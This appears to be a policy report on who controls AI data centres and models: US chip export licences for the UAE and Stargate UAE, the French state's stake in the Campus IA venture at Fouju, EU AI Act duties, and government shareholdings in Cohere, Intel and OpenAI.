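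Arbitration works only if Microsoft chooses to use it. Microsoft owns part of G42 and sells cloud services through it, so a heavy penalty would hurt its own investment and anger a large customer. The two governments probably can't start the arbitration themselves, because they are not parties to the agreement. The Commerce Department could still punish a breach if it had made the same promises a condition of a chip licence. OpenAI and Oracle did not sign the agreement either, so it may not cover what they do at Stargate UAE.

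### How a chip licence works after delivery

An exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, for permission to send a certain number of chips to a named recipient. BIS can attach several kinds of condition:

- The chips must stay at a named site unless BIS agrees to a move.
- The recipient must check who its customers are and refuse those that US rules exclude.
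- The data centre must meet security standards, such as limits on who can enter the machine rooms.
- The recipient must report where the chips are and who uses them, and let American officials inspect them.
- BIS can suspend or revoke the licence.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps individual licences confidential, but it has published the terms for some chip sales to China in the Federal Register. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. The exporter may not ship more of a product to China and Macau than half the amount it sells for use in the United States. Licences for the Gulf may contain similar terms.

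American export law continues to apply to the chips after they arrive. A company in Abu Dhabi might need new permission to send them to another country or hand them to another company in the UAE. People who break the rules risk fines, prison or a ban on receiving American goods. But revoking a licence only stops future shipments. BIS cannot remotely turn off chips already in a data centre, though it can forbid American companies to service chips obtained or used illegally.

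These conditions mostly concern who has the chips and where the chips are. A data centre could meet all of them while hosting a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities.

### From licences to a list of names

The United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to the Gulf in 2023. Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that the Biden administration had let it bring the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older chip, to the UAE. The Trump administration had approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025. Later in November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

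These approvals followed an AI cooperation framework that the US and UAE governments signed in May 2025. The UAE promised to match its data centres with investments in American ones and has since reaffirmed that commitment, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). It also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, The Straits Times reported.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for certain recipients in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them:

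| Recipient | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed; state-owned companies are not included |
| G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed, with no expiry date |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
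| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

Both the company that receives the chips and every end user must be on the list. The law firm Skadden's guide, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), tells exporters to check this and to keep screening for sanctions and forbidden uses. A company applying to join the list can expect an answer within 30 days. The Secretary of Commerce decides after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

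Squire Patton Boggs, another law firm, disputes press reports that the rule made this hardware licence-free for the whole UAE, because BIS must still approve each recipient by name. The correction is fair, but the rule is still a large change for the companies on the list. BIS normally attaches its conditions to licences, so a company that needs no licence has no such conditions to meet. The July rule does not set a security standard for the data centres or require regular reports on who uses the chips. Such duties may still apply under G42's older licences or the 2025 framework, but the licences are confidential and the framework's full text does not appear to be public.

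Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment, so Humain still needs licences. In November 2026 another BIS rule formally restored the licence requirement for a group of countries including Saudi Arabia.

The November rule also restricts remote access. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for significant computing power equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and BIS counts the combined capacity of linked data centres.

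This control also applies to companies on the July list, because BIS put it in the part of the export regulations that covers end uses, and being on the list does not exempt a company from that part. It applies even if a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer years after the chips arrive. BIS has therefore loosened its rules on who can own chips in the UAE but tightened those on who can rent them.

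### Who controls what at Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE was close to opening at the end of 2026. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, had finished two buildings that will provide the first 200 megawatts. The site was then entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. During commissioning, engineers test the power, cooling and machines before customers use them, so the cluster was probably not yet running anyone's model.

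| Role | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Builder | Khazna, for G42 |
| Owner of the buildings | Probably Khazna or another G42 company |
| Owner of the chips | Not public |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle, according to the partners' 2025 announcement |
| Tenant | Probably OpenAI, for at least part of the capacity |
| Holder of the weights | The developer of each model, so OpenAI for its own |

The most important unknown is who will own the chips. If G42 buys them, it may need a new approval for any shipment after 6 April 2027, a deadline that does not apply if Oracle buys them. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* reported in September 2025 that American customers would use and sell the computing power from a G42 facility. This suggests American companies will decide who gets access to most of that computing power, whoever owns the chips.

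To answer requests in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI would have to load a copy of its model onto the machines there, and an intruder could steal that copy. In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on weights. The decision to send a copy to Abu Dhabi therefore rests mainly with OpenAI, although the US government has other ways to restrict American laboratories' models.

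The first 200 megawatts are a fifth of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt and 4% of the full 5-gigawatt campus. Planners originally wanted to build the whole campus on one 26-square-kilometre site near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. The newer plan would disperse the later phases and put some facilities underground or inside mountains, so inspectors would have many more places to visit. The July rule does not tie G42's chips to particular sites, because it leaves the company's address blank.

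### What would happen if a local customer misused a model?

Suppose a freight company in Dubai pays for an OpenAI model that runs at Stargate UAE. An employee uses it to find a weakness in a rival's booking system, then to write a program that steals the rival's customer records.

OpenAI would probably notice first. As the service provider, it can see requests and answers, unless it has agreed not to keep them for this customer, and it can search them automatically for signs of hacking. It could block the account within minutes, look for similar requests from other accounts, and save the logs for investigators. But it could not recover the stolen records or stop the employee from continuing with an open-weight model on the freight company's own computers.

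G42 would see much less. Khazna would know how much power the buildings were using, but one customer's requests would make no visible difference. It could cut the power to a hall, but that would also stop the service for everyone else. G42 would know more if the freight company had bought its access through Core42, which would then know the customer's identity and could end its contract. OpenAI, however, might see only Core42's account. Core42 and OpenAI would have to share information to work out what had happened, and their contract might not say how quickly they must do so.

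The UAE authorities would most likely hear about the theft from the rival or from OpenAI. Hacking is a crime in the UAE, so the police could arrest the employee, seize computers and ask OpenAI for its logs. The authorities could also order G42 or Core42 to stop serving the freight company.

The Commerce Department would probably notice nothing at the time, because the chips would be in the right place and the companies running them would be on its list. The term "end user" in the export rules seems likely to cover only those who receive the chips themselves. If so, the freight company would not be an end user and could use the model without approval from BIS. After a complaint, BIS could question OpenAI and Oracle, send an official to the site and restrict American exports to the freight company, but this would take weeks at best. Even if the freight company had a Chinese parent, the November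 rule would not help much, because a few people using a chatbot need far less computing power than the rule's threshold.

The outcome could be quite different if the customer were a UAE government agency. OpenAI could still block the account, but the police might not want to investigate, and the agency would be an approved recipient of American chips. OpenAI would also have more to lose, so it would think hard before suspending the account. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the company has signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies, and that funds from the region were discussing an investment in its next financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

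OpenAI might also see nothing if a customer rented machines from Core42 or Oracle and ran its own model on them. The only records would then be the usage records kept by Core42 or Oracle.

### Can Washington rely on these controls?

Critics doubt that secret terms can provide much accountability. If Microsoft decided to overlook a breach of its agreement with G42, nobody outside the two companies and perhaps the two governments would know about it. G42 says it takes its obligations seriously. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that the company was "accountable" for the safety of any data American partners shared with it (Fortune, 2023). G42 is accountable in the sense that it could lose its access to American technology, but Xiao's assurance gives its other customers no way to find out whether the company has kept its word. The companies have good reasons to hide the details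 of their security systems, but these reasons don't apply to the list of forbidden uses, the penalties or the number of breaches.

Inspection is another weak point. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE, but had only about a dozen such officers worldwide in 2024. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, argued in 2025 that inspection was easy because AI chips sit in racks weighing about two tons, which an official could count by visiting the data centre. Counting racks is a good way to check that chips haven't been smuggled to China, but it can't show who is using them remotely.

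In February 2026, G42 went further than allowing visits and built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, rejected criticism of the July rule as inaccurate and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security. Automatic monitoring could make up for a shortage of inspectors. But it is unclear what the system records and who in Washington reads the results, and a system that tracks chips would not have detected the freight company.

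Concerns about the commercial ties between officials on both sides are harder to answer. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale* reports that officials and entities linked to the UAE invested half a billion dollars in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon backed the deal. The senators count at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE. MGX also used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to pay for its investment in Binance. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that, after the July rule provided for a favourable review for MGX, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify.

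Trump has said that he did not know about the investment and that his sons run the business. The Commerce Department justifies easing the controls by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its support during the war with Iran and its commitment to prevent the misuse of American technology. These are real reasons, and the Democrats' report gives only one party's view. The order of events does not prove that the money influenced the decisions. The conflict of interest still matters because much of this control is discretionary. BIS can add G42 to a list, extend its approval or ignore a breach without a public hearing. An official who wanted to punish G42 would know that its chairman had invested in the president's family business.

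Washington's leverage may also weaken over time. Once 200 megawatts of chips are running in Abu Dhabi, Washington can no longer threaten to withhold them, and they will remain useful for several years. The usual reply is that G42 will still want later generations of chips. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers supports this, as does its acceptance of American monitoring while it was still seeking permanent access to chips. Control over future chips suits slow demands, such as replacing a supplier, but is much less useful in an emergency, when someone has to stop a model the same day. For that, Washington would need OpenAI or Oracle, which have their own staff and systems and must obey American law.

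Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must reapply if they have not become American companies by April 2027, which gives the Commerce Department a chance to ask for more. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. A sale could give American shareholders the votes to replace G42's board, which neither Microsoft nor BIS can do now. Without a sale, BIS could make a new approval conditional on a published summary of G42's security duties and prompt reports of serious misuse, including misuse by government agencies.

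## What does the French state control in the Campus IA joint venture?

The French state owns part of Campus IA, the joint venture at Fouju, through Bpifrance. Its stake is smaller than that of the largest shareholder, MGX, an Emirati state-backed fund. The French state also regulates the project and controls the companies that run the grid and generate most of the country's electricity.

The village has about 650 residents. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP story from June 2026, puts the cost of the planned campus at €50 billion. When the partners announced the venture in May 2025, they expected construction to start in the second half of 2026 and the campus to open by 2028, according to École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025). The site would eventually draw 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output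 of a large nuclear reactor.

In January 2026 RTE agreed to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and a second stage of 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. The announcement is unclear about whether the 700 megawatts include the first 240, so the site could have 700 or 940 megawatts by then. In June the partners said they wanted up to 3 gigawatts across France and would soon choose a second site, Gulf Today reported.

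### A company that sells land

Campus IA may never operate computers itself. Thierry Sommelet, who represents Bpifrance on its board, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath in April 2026 that the company buys land, arranges grid connections and building permits, and then resells plots to data-centre developers (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026). The developers pay partly in cash and partly with a stake in their own projects, and they find their own customers. Sommelet expected Khazna, the Emirati data-centre company, to operate part of the site.

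The shareholders have not published their percentages. Petitjean (2026), in *MGX, the shady Emirati fund behind France’s flagship “sovereign” data center project*, worked them out from partly redacted filings in the French company register: 70% for MGX, 25% for Bpifrance, 4% for Nvidia and 1% for Mistral. MGX was the only shareholder for the company's first eight months, until the other three bought in in December. An MGX executive, Thibaud Desfossés, runs Campus IA.

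These stakes give Bpifrance little power by themselves. In an ordinary French public limited company, two-thirds of the votes cast can change the articles of association. MGX has more than that, since the other three shareholders together hold only 30%. Many joint ventures use a more flexible legal form whose articles can require larger majorities, but Bpifrance would have had to negotiate for them. Any veto it obtained may be in the shareholders' agreement, which is confidential. When the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked what Bpifrance had obtained to protect French sovereignty, Sommelet replied that the bank might answer some of this in writing. Petitjean reports that the developers called the same information a trade secret at public meetings in Fouju.

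The register of beneficial owners is not much help. France closed it to the general public in 2024, although journalists and others can apply for access if they show a legitimate interest. Even with access, they might find only the chief executive's name in the entry for Campus IA. A company lists the people who ultimately hold more than 25% of its shares or votes, or who control it in another way. If nobody fits, it lists its legal representative instead.

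Bpifrance's share is also smaller in any data centre that Campus IA only partly owns. If Campus IA accepted a 10% stake in a developer's data centre as part of the price of a plot, Bpifrance would indirectly own 2.5% of that data centre.

### What Bpifrance could ask for

Sommelet told the Assemblée nationale that Bpifrance's job was to keep the headquarters in France, attract French and European developers, and secure benefits for research and education. He did not list model safety among the goals. His colleague Arnaud Caudoux said the bank can warn the start-ups it partly owns against depending on a single cloud provider, but cannot forbid it. Bpifrance's warnings probably have more influence at Campus IA, because the venture needs the French government's goodwill, but MGX can still outvote the bank unless the agreement provides otherwise.

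A veto over sales to companies that other shareholders partly own would be especially useful to Bpifrance. MGX owns part of Khazna, so if Campus IA sold Khazna a plot, MGX would have an interest on both sides of the sale. A careful minority shareholder would insist on the right to approve such deals, but Bpifrance has not revealed whether it has that right.

The bank's best opportunity to secure safety terms comes before the plots are sold. In April 2026 no developer or tenant had signed, and Sommelet said that demand was three to four times what the site could supply. Campus IA could therefore choose among developers and require each of them to put a safety clause in its tenants' contracts, such as a right to suspend a tenant that refused an independent test of a dangerous model. Leasing the plots long-term would be better than selling them, because Campus IA could end the lease of a developer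 that broke its terms, whereas a buyer's promise might not bind the next owner.

Bpifrance gets another chance to set terms when the joint venture raises new capital. The shareholders already put in more money in March 2026, and building 3 gigawatts of capacity will take far more. Bpifrance has experience with conditional funding: it pays grants under the government's France 2030 programme in stages, as projects reach agreed milestones.

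Most of the demand at Fouju is American, according to Sommelet. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (Chatelain, 2026) concluded that the data centres planned in France will mainly benefit hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, spoke of a "pivotal role" for the company when the venture was announced, but a year later he told the inquiry under oath that its role was very minor, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He expected Campus IA to be one of Mistral's suppliers.

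Mistral also has machines elsewhere. NVIDIA reports that Mistral's first French cluster is already running and that Mistral is aiming for 200 megawatts across Europe by 2027. If an operator at Fouju cut off Mistral's access, the company could continue on its own equipment.

### The state's other roles

| Role | Who acts for the state | What they can refuse or stop | Use in a safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
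| Investor | Bpifrance | Whatever the shareholders' agreement allows | Could seek conditions when plots are sold or leased |
| Power supplier | EDF | Its own supply contract | Very little, because customers can buy power from others |
| Grid operator | RTE | A connection, on technical grounds | Could cut off a site, but not a single model |
| Planning authority | Local authorities and the prefect | Building and environmental permits | Covers the site, not the models |
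| Screener of foreign investment | The economy minister | Some foreign purchases of French businesses | Could impose security conditions on a new owner |
| Customer | Ministries, agencies and the army | Their own purchases and use | Can test, restrict and switch off their own copy |

The state could routinely veto a safety decision only as a customer, and that veto covers only its own use. Mistral often installs its software on a client's machines, which lets the client switch it off without asking anyone. Its public clients include the national employment agency and the armed forces ministry. Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral explains how reliable its tools are but claims no say over what the army does with them, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. The army could therefore refuse a model that failed its tests, but it could not stop Mistral from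 selling the same model to someone else or training a more capable one.

Electricity gives the state less control over Campus IA than it might seem to. The state owns all of EDF, which owns just over half of RTE, and Campus IA was the first project to use a fast-track procedure for grid connections that the government had promoted at its AI summit in February 2025. But European law requires neutral access to the grid. Mensch said the law doesn't currently let France hold back capacity from American companies, though he would like European ones to get more of it. RTE would find it at least as hard to refuse a customer because a tenant had skipped a safety test. Even cutting the power might not stop a model at once, because large sites have backup generators.

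Planning officials have won concessions from the developers. Local authorities did not want the campus to draw on groundwater, so the developers promised to use no outside water for cooling. The developers also enlarged the site after finding birds that needed room to nest. The regional environmental authority called the scale of the project "extraordinary", but its opinion is only advisory. None of these bodies can withhold a permit because of the AI models a tenant might train there.

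The company inspecting the construction also has financial ties to the joint venture's owners. SOCOTEC (2026) announced that it was doing the technical inspection of the construction and coordinating safety on site. According to Petitjean, Bpifrance and Mubadala, one of MGX's two parents, jointly bought a stake in SOCOTEC in 2024. An inspector of AI models at Fouju should have different shareholders, although these ties are not evidence that SOCOTEC's inspection is bad.

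On paper, the state's power to screen foreign investment is its closest equivalent to a veto. An official told another inquiry of the Assemblée nationale that France can control foreign investment when public security, public order or national defence requires it. Investors from outside Europe need the economy minister's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive activity, or to acquire more than 25% of its voting rights. Sensitive activities include some data hosting and research on AI. The minister can refuse, or approve on conditions and penalise an investor who breaks them.

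The screening rules mainly cover purchases of existing businesses and generally exempt foreign investors who start new ones on empty land. Campus IA was an inactive shell company when MGX took it over, so the deal may not have needed approval. Linklaters, Bpifrance's law firm, had a foreign-investment specialist on its team, so somebody probably considered the issue, but this does not establish whether approval was needed. The ministry does not publish its decisions on individual investments.

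Screening could matter more if a company from outside Europe later bought a working data centre at Fouju. The minister might then be able to require a local security team or guaranteed service for French public bodies. Requiring the new owner to have its tenants' models tested would be unusual, and the minister would have to show that the requirement protected public security.

In an emergency, the French government could probably have the police or a court order any data centre operator in France to turn off its machines, even if the state owns no share in the data centre. Bpifrance's stake also gives the state a say in which developers Campus IA chooses, but MGX, an Emirati fund, has a larger say because it owns 70%.

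### Whom the AI Act holds responsible

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. A company that only owns the land, the building or the chips is neither a provider nor a deployer.

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the machines that hold it.

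A tenant using all of the first 240 megawatts at Fouju could pass the threshold of 10^25 operations in less than two days, if the chips were as fast as Nvidia's B200. Mensch estimated that each AI chip needs about two kilowatts, so that much power could run roughly 85,000 chips after allowing for cooling and other overheads.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

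| Party | Status under the AI Act | Main duties in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, offering its own model in the EU | Provider | Documentation and copyright; testing, risk reduction and incident reports if the model has systemic risk |
| An American developer that trains at Fouju and sells in the EU | Provider | The same, and it must appoint a representative in the EU |
| An American developer that trains at Fouju and sells only elsewhere | Probably outside the Act for that model | Probably none |
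| A French agency using Mistral's model | Deployer | No banned uses; most other duties come later |
| Khazna, running a data centre | Neither | None for its tenants' models |
| Campus IA | Neither | None for its tenants' models |

The third row shows a real gap in the Act. The Act applies when a provider puts a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place, so training in France does not trigger it. The largest American developers sell in Europe, which limits the problem. But a developer could train a model at Fouju and keep it for internal use or release it in the United States first, and the AI Office might have no authority over the model until it reached the EU market.

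The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The French army has the firmest control over its own copy of a Mistral model, but it has no duties as a deployer under the Act when it uses the system only for defence. Mistral still has a provider's duties if it sells the underlying model on the civilian market.

The financial threat to Mistral is moderate. The maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mensch was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of 2026, which would make the maximum fine about €30 million. Investors valued the company at more than €21 billion in September, according to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026). An order to withdraw a model would hurt Mistral more, unless it came after the company had published the weights.

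The same company can also have different duties for different models. Microsoft has agreed to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity, in a deal that La Clé Publique puts at several billion dollars. If Microsoft ran one of its own models on those machines, Microsoft would be that model's provider. Mistral could cut off the machines, but the AI Act would not require it to, or even to ask what Microsoft was running.

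The AI Act's duty to protect the machines may partly make up for this. A provider whose model has systemic risk cannot meet that duty alone if someone else runs the building, so it will need promises from the operator about guards, access and logs. The Act could therefore put more safety terms into the contracts at Fouju than the public shareholder does.

Data-centre operators also have cybersecurity duties under a separate EU directive, NIS2, which requires them to manage risks and report significant incidents. France was late in writing it into national law. In July 2026 the inquiry's president, Philippe Latombe, complained in his foreword to Chatelain's report that the bill had still not been debated in the full chamber, and that the Commission might take France to court. Even once the law applies, an operator would have to report a break-in but would not have to report that a tenant had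 decided to train a dangerous model.

### How the EU's gigafactories would differ

The EU wants to help pay for several very large computing sites, which it calls AI gigafactories. Under the funding rules the Commission proposed in July 2025, the EU would contribute up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the host countries would contribute at least as much. If each contributed 17%, private investors would pay about two-thirds.

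The public side would get computing time in proportion to its contribution and could give it to researchers, start-ups and public bodies. The private consortium would sell the rest. At Campus IA, by contrast, Bpifrance was still negotiating in April 2026 over whether research would get money or cheaper computing time. The only agreement Sommelet could point to was one with École Polytechnique to fund doctoral research.

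EuroHPC, the joint EU body that already buys supercomputers for European researchers, would run the selection and supervise the funding agreements. Companies were still preparing bids in October 2026. Boero (2026) reported in *Après la Finlande, le français Bull veut bâtir la première gigafactory IA* that the French computer maker Bull and the Czech operator ČRA had signed a memorandum to propose a site in the Czech Republic. The French state agreed in 2025 to buy Bull from the IT group Atos, so a French state company could supply a site where French planners and ministers have no authority.

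EuroHPC could refuse public computing time to a project that had no plan for testing a dangerous model. This would give it more direct power over training than the French state is known to have at Fouju, but not over the computing time that the consortium sells. Tenants who bought that time would have the same AI Act duties as those at Campus IA, and the AI Office would depend largely on developers to report their own models. If operators had to tell the office about very large training runs, it would have a second source of information at both kinds of site.

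## What does a government gain from a minority stake in an AI laboratory?

At Fouju, the French state bought into a company that sells land, and whichever developers train models there will make most of the safety decisions. Canada has bought into a developer itself, committing up to C$1.6 billion on 29 October 2026 to Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. This is probably the largest federal investment ever made in the shares of a single private technology company, according to BetaKit's *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026).

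### What Canada got from Cohere

Ottawa will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its progress. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) lists what the company promised in return:

- to keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada
- to create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030
- to commit at least C$1.7 billion to more computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030
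- to invest in Canadian research partnerships and create openings for students
- to keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The list does not include a board seat or veto for the government, or the size of its shareholding. *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms.

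At McIntyre's valuation of C$35.7 billion, C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5% of Cohere. If that valuation leaves out the C$7 billion that Cohere hopes to raise in this round, the share would be closer to 3.7%. Either figure could change, because Canada may not invest the full amount and Cohere (2026) has announced only the initial close of the round. The total federal interest is somewhat larger, because Cohere's investors also include a federal development bank, a federal export credit agency and the federal manager of public servants' pensions (Hemmadi, 2025, *Cohere raises another US$100M as BDC joins backers*).

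Schwarz Group, Germany's largest retailer, is leading the round. It was a major investor in Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer that agreed in April 2026 to merge with Cohere. Schwarz then made a "structured financing commitment" of US$600 million to the combined company, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startups Cohere, Aleph Alpha to merge with $600M in new funding* (2026). Canada has pledged roughly twice as much, but Schwarz may still end up with more power, because a lead investor usually negotiates the terms of a round and structured financing often comes with special protections. Schwarz also runs a cloud business, so it could operate some of Cohere's machines as well as own part of the company.

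Cohere's promise to stay in Canada probably matters most for safety. A Canadian court can give orders to a Canadian company and its directors much more easily than to one that has moved to California. But Leslyn Lewis, the opposition's spokeswoman on AI, has asked what would happen if someone bought Cohere or the company broke its commitments. Canada can already review foreign takeovers on national security grounds, and it can withhold later payments. After the last payment, the government would need another remedy, such as a right to sell its shares back to the company.

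The promise about the AI Safety Institute is weaker, because Cohere was already working with the institute and the published terms do not require the company to submit a model for testing before release or to wait for the results. The government could have made an outside test a condition of the next payment. Instead, it has said it will track commitments that include jobs and investment.

*Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026) quotes Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, an economic policy campaign group, who objects that Ottawa is now the owner, funder, customer and regulator of the same companies. The first three roles are easy to document. The government had already contributed up to C$240 million to a Cohere computing project (Government of Canada, 2025). The Logic, a business news site, reports that Cohere has contracts with the innovation department and an intelligence agency, and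 one worth C$339,000 to supply models for the civil service's AI assistant. Ottawa's role as regulator is still limited, since a bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died in Parliament in January 2025. If Canada writes a new one, ministers will draft rules for a company whose success Prime Minister Mark Carney has described as "in all our interests".

### Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the United States agreed to buy 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. According to Intel's announcement, most of the money came from grants that the government had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5% at $20 a share, which it can use only if Intel's stake in its chip-manufacturing business falls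 below 51%.

Washington gave up some power in this exchange, because the new agreement cancelled the profit-sharing terms and the right to take money back that had come with Intel's earlier grants. The government became a large shareholder but had less control over how Intel used the money than a grant-giver normally has. The warrant does discourage Intel from selling its factories, because a sale would let the government buy cheap shares at other shareholders' expense. But a similar warrant for AI safety would have a perverse effect, because the government would profit if a laboratory released a model without testing it.

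At US Steel, the government instead got a golden share when it approved the company's merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and certain other decisions, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*. A similar veto at an AI laboratory could cover the release of model weights or the start of a large training run.

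### OpenAI's 5% and Sanders's 50%

OpenAI first suggested giving the US government some of its shares around spring 2025. The idea became public in June 2026, when President Trump confirmed the talks. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI would donate the shares to an investment fund, which might pay dividends to American households. Trump spoke of making the public "a partner with the companies".

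In early July the Financial Times put the proposed stake in OpenAI at 5% and reported that other leading developers might give the same share. Deutscher calculates that 5% of OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at its most recent valuation of $852 billion, and that 5% of Anthropic was worth $48.25 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan may have needed an act of Congress.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, proposed in June that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. If those shares carried ordinary votes, the government could block any shareholder resolution and strongly influence who sat on the board. A 50% holding would give it far more control than a 5% gift, although Trump remarked that his economic ideas and Sanders's were not so far apart. It is unclear whether either plan had advanced by December 2026.

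A government buying a stake can withhold its money until it gets the terms it wants, as Canada could have done. It has less leverage over a donated stake, because the donor largely decides what to give. Unusually, OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, so even a 5% voting stake would not give the government a board seat unless the foundation agreed.

Two state governments got firmer safety terms from OpenAI without owning any of it. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, got it to commit that its foundation's safety committee would keep the authority to halt a release. They had this leverage because OpenAI needed them not to oppose the restructuring.

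### How Washington withdrew two models without owning a share

The federal government then showed how much it could do with no stake at all.

1. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described this as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Just Security, a legal affairs site, argues that a compulsory scheme would have needed a basis in statute, and the order cited none.
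2. On 12 June, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the government acted against Anthropic. The Commerce Department used export controls, the same body of law that it applies to chips bound for the Gulf. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of a model called Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models altogether, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.
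3. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reports, and it objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default".
4. On 1 July the Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic, which restored its models after 19 days.
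5. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, The Information reported.

Analysts with different politics agree that the review system is effectively mandatory. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had called it involuntary preapproval by late June. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats it as licensing in practice. They are right about the effect, because a developer that has watched the government take a rival's best models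 off the market will find it hard to decline a voluntary review.

The table compares the power that each arrangement gives a government over the release of a model.

| Arrangement | State's share | Known powers | Could it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada in Cohere | About 4% | Payment in stages; promises on location, jobs and computing | Perhaps, by withholding a payment |
| United States in Intel | 9.9% | Votes, mostly pledged to the board | No, if a laboratory accepted the same terms |
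| US Steel's golden share | Not an ordinary stake | Veto over plant closures and some other decisions | Yes, if the veto covered releases |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% | Not settled | Not without special rights |
| Sanders's proposal | 50% | Probably a large say over the board | Probably, by changing the directors |
| Export controls on Anthropic | None | Restrictions on foreign access | Yes, and it did |

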